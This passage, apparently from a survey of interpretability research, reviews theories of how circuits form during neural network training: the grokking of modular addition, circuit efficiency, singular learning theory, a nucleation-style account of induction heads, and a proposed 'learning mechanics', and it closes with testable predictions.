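A full theory of circuit formation would predict, from a model's architecture, training method and data, which circuit forms for a behaviour, when it forms, which weights it occupies and which texts cause it. The symmetry theory of copying predicts some of these for one family of artificial tasks. Several other proposals are more general, and most came from work on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right.

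### A circuit that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the circuit behind one case of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap around to 0 after 112, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all the training pairs right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the other pairs.

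The model turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the embedding of $a$ holds the sine and cosine of $2\pi ka/113$. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for $a$ and $b$ into the sine and cosine for $a+b$, and the output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

A cosine is largest at zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several together widens the gap. This model used five. Removing any one of them from the logits made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

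Nanda and colleagues then tracked the five frequencies through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorised the examples without using these frequencies. The circuit grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but the loss on new pairs stayed high. The loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. An abrupt change in behaviour can therefore follow a long, gradual change in the weights. But the team could measure the gradual change only because they already knew the final circuit, and they had no way to predict when the loss would fall.

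The task alone doesn't determine the details of the circuit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on addition modulo 31. Networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy, and networks trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3.

Researchers have also not settled why training produces these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) writes the weights as sums of waves and derives how gradient descent changes each wave. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes an earlier analysis of this kind for assuming a link between waves and addition, and instead tries to derive the waves from the largest terms of the gradient on the training data.

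### Do cheaper circuits win?

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the late switch by the cost of each circuit. With weight decay of strength $\alpha$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Varma and colleagues propose that the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Once both exist, gradient descent can lower the sum of the training loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

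A memorising circuit needs more squared weight with every new example, while a circuit that applies a general rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight to give confident answers, and the memorising circuit needs 0.05 units per example. The memorising circuit then needs less squared weight than the general one below 2,000 examples, and more above.

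Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict two effects that nobody had reported. First, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Networks did this below a sharp threshold in the number of examples, and this threshold hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Second, some networks trained near the threshold might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs there, at least six settled at middling accuracy on new pairs. Successful predictions are stronger evidence for a theory than a good fit to known curves.

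The account still doesn't explain most of the list. It takes the two types of circuit as given, and Varma and colleagues say they don't know why general circuits develop more slowly or how the random starting weights determine which one forms. Grokking happens even without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must also favour general circuits. Varma and colleagues also say efficiency is harder to define in a language model, where no circuit predicts the training text perfectly and many circuits contribute to each prediction. But they suggest a link to language models, because in some small transformers memorised answers later replace copying by induction heads unless training includes weight decay, as one would expect if induction is the more efficient circuit.

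*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports a similar competition between groups of neurons. The network was given lists of 40 entries, each 1 or −1, and trained to output the product of three of them. The three positions were the same in every list, but the network had to learn them from examples. Most of its 1,000 neurons mattered while it was memorising. Shortly before it grokked, the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while the others shrank. The final subnetwork had six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. Four would have been enough, so training doesn't always find the smallest circuit.

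Merrill and colleagues also found that the early network may not be purely memorising. Before grokking, a transformer learning modular addition was as accurate on new pairs as a model would be if it treated $a+b$ and $b+a$ as the same sum. This complicates the efficiency account, which assumes that there are no intermediate circuits between the memorising and general ones.

Grokking now looks like a less reliable sign of when a circuit forms. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and that grokking only connects memorised facts to circuits that already exist. It also reports late jumps in accuracy without the expected circuit. The models studied reuse the same weights in several layers, so these results may not hold for standard transformers.

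Researchers have made some progress on timing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising, and uses the measured speed of each to predict which model sizes will generalise only after a delay. It correctly predicted that consistent grokking would become rarer for modular arithmetic with larger primes. Even so, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) presents the length of the delay as an open question.

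Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for the same delay in ordinary language-model training. They took many pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and identified the shortest phrase containing the contrast in each pair, so that they could track the model's exposure to it. Generalisation came late for all five grammatical phenomena they studied. They also measured how the model represents grammar before and after it generalised, but these measurements are not enough to identify the circuit responsible.

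### How much room is there around a solution?

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models, measures simplicity without referring to the size of the weights. Take a trained set of weights $w^*$ and all nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than $\varepsilon$. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the volume of this region, for small $\varepsilon$, as

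$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the logarithm is a smaller correction. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the disc 100-fold but the strip only 10-fold. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much, and the solution counts as simpler.

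The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of following one path through them. After $n$ examples, the most probable region is, to a good approximation, the one with the lowest

$$F = nL + \lambda\log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A's, but a coefficient 50 higher. With 100,000 examples, B's accuracy saves 100 and its complexity costs about 576, so A is favoured. With a million examples, B saves 1,000 and costs about 691, so B is favoured. More data can therefore cause an abrupt switch to a more complex solution.

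Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the IOI circuit). Wang's team trained a two-layer attention-only transformer and estimated the coefficient separately for each head's weights. The coefficients of heads of the same type followed similar curves through training, although the method needs no list of types in advance. Heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise common token sequences, while those with lower ones tended to follow simple rules such as induction or bracket matching. The analysis also revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences that other tokens can interrupt.

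This is useful for detecting heads as they specialise, but it doesn't predict which head will take which role. The estimates take a lot of compute, and so far researchers have made them for single heads only in toy models. Gradient descent also doesn't have to end up where a Bayesian learner would. Wang and Murfet relied on the Bayesian preference when they chose data for their bracket experiments, and the results only partly fitted the theory.

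### Circuits as droplets

A measure of which solution is preferred doesn't say how long a model takes to reach it. In July 2026, Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposed a law for the rate. In a cooling vapour, molecules clump together by chance, but small clumps evaporate again, and a droplet grows only once enough molecules have met. Dong, an independent researcher, argues that circuits with several parts form in a similar way. All the missing parts must line up at once, because having only some of them brings no benefit. The rate of formation is

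$$J = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D$$

- $N$ is the number of available sites, such as heads without a fixed role.
- $\nu$ is how often an attempt occurs.
- $\sigma(c)$ is the drive from the data, which is zero until the share $c$ of relevant text passes a minimum.
- $K$ is the number of missing parts, and $\beta$ is the cost of each.
- $D$ is the rate at which partly or fully formed circuits break up.

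The exponential comes from multiplying the probabilities of independent parts. If each part is in place in one attempt out of ten, three parts are in place together in one attempt out of 1,000, and four in one out of 10,000.

Dong tested this by training small transformers to report whether the sum of several selected bits was odd. In this task, a model that uses all but one of the selected bits does no better than guessing. Some of the models already had part of the circuit. When three parts were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. The wait seemed to depend on the number of missing parts rather than the total number of parts. But the uncertainty is large, since the ranges for the three medians all include all values from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

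In five Pythia language models, induction heads took about 1.24 times as long to appear in training as the previous-token heads they depend on. Dong tested this ratio by using it, unchanged, to predict when induction heads would appear in six other Pythia models. The median error was 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, had almost exactly the same ratio.

Dong also mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text. In a model with 70 million parameters, induction formed in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up at most 26% of the data, but in four of five runs at 28%. Training on plain text first made induction slower to form, and after 3,600 steps of plain text it no longer formed within the time allowed. Resetting the query and key weights restored the ability to learn induction in six of six runs, while resetting the value and output weights did so in none. Few results identify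 which weights limit a circuit's formation, though the samples here are small.

None of this establishes the droplet mechanism. The forecast requires only a stable ratio between two arrival times, and other mechanisms could produce one. Dong estimates $\beta$ at about 0.23 for Pythia, so each extra part lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. The circuits that Dong measured directly have two to four parts, and over that range a straight line fits the waiting times as well as an exponential.

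In another test, Dong removed one part at a time from circuits for seven abilities in Pythia models. Across 32 cases, a median of 17% of the ability remained, far less than if each part contributed an equal share. But the test is partly circular, because Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it alone destroyed the ability. Only 22 of the 32 cases passed the stricter test Dong had set in advance. And a finished circuit can depend on every part even if training built it gradually, with each part bringing some benefit.

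Dong withdrew some measurements after finding that the models had used a shortcut. With all the constants fixed, the law predicted the results for two new combinations of settings to within 1% and 8%, but missed a third by 112%. By the end of training, copying did not depend on any single head in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, so the method for counting parts no longer worked. The droplet interpretation also relies on an unproved assumption about how thoroughly training explores the possible weights. Dong says the measured constants apply to these short experiments and not to full-scale training.

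Muşat and colleagues' theory of copying explains the same sudden appearance without chance, because each part helps the next one grow. Dong's small models showed both patterns. On easy tasks, runs with different starting weights learned at nearly the same step, but on the hardest tasks the learning times varied as they would for random events. It isn't yet clear which pattern fits induction heads in a real language model.

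### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues believe that a mathematical theory of training is possible, and in April 2026 they named it learning mechanics. They argue that it could put the study of circuits on firmer ground by examining four assumptions that researchers usually make without proof:

- Linear representation: features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Locality: features and circuits are in particular parts of the model.
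- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complex computations are combinations of simpler, separate ones.

A theory of learning could show when training produces each property and when it doesn't. The toy models of superposition give a small example. Whether the network stored extra features at oblique angles depended on how rarely the features were active. Training doesn't always produce compositionality, since the network that had to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder.

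Simon and colleagues also ask whether training minimises some kind of complexity, and whether this produces sparse features and circuits. The efficiency account and singular learning theory each suggest a measure of complexity, but neither has been shown to hold in general.

Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers can now measure every weight and gradient, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Sceptics also object that theorists understand only very simple networks, and Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are already useful. For example, researchers can use theory to set a learning rate on a small model that also works on a much larger one.

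Others say that the field really needs a theory of data, or that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but say it must be joined to an account of how models learn from data. They compare the study of behaviour to psychology, and think it is needed alongside the approaches they compare to physics and biology. A last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that human oversight requires a theory people can follow, and they expect human experts to remain involved in the main advances.

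These replies make a reasonable case for trying, but they don't show that the theory will explain individual circuits. The successes they cite mostly concern overall quantities such as the loss or the best learning rate, and a theory could predict these accurately without predicting which attention heads will do the copying.

### What nobody can yet predict

| Theory | Which circuit | When | In which weights | From which data |
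|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry theory of copying | derived for artificial list tasks | how the time grows with list length, in a reduced model | a pattern across the matrices, but not which heads | artificial lists |
| Circuit efficiency | the cheaper of two known types | no | no | a minimum number of examples |
| Singular learning theory | the simpler of two equally good solutions | detects changes as they happen | measures heads one at a time | indirectly |
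| Droplet theory | no, the parts must be known | relative to an earlier part, for induction | query and key weights limit late learning | a minimum share of repeated text |

A successful theory must fit several findings about real models. Repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads, although no special batch triggers their formation. The heads that carry out a behaviour can change while the behaviour stays the same. Barez and colleagues report that the order in which models acquire abilities depends strongly on the statistics of the data, and that the timing is largely consistent across random starts. A theory must therefore explain why the timing is largely consistent even though the components vary. It must also define what it predicts, since searches can find many different sets of edges for one behaviour.

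Researchers could test some predictions now:

- If induction heads form by chance, copies of a model that continue from the same early checkpoint with different data orders should acquire them at widely varying times. If hidden progress drives the process, the times should be close together.
- Dong predicts that the delay between the two heads depends on the number of heads in each layer. With 16 heads in the previous-token head's layer and 8 in the induction head's, the ratio should rise from about 1.24 to about 2.5.
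- Musat and colleagues' formula for how memorising weakens the gradient for induction could be checked in small language models by varying how often common phrases have unusual endings.
- The efficiency account implies that further training on a small enough set of examples should replace a general circuit with memorised answers, at a threshold that doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

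All these tests concern copying or a simple choice between memorising and generalising. The proofs about copying cover small attention-only models on artificial tasks, and the analyses of modular addition include neurons but cover only one kind of sum. Nobody has derived the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small or the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b from the models' training text. Most other circuits described in real language models also lack a theory of how they formed.
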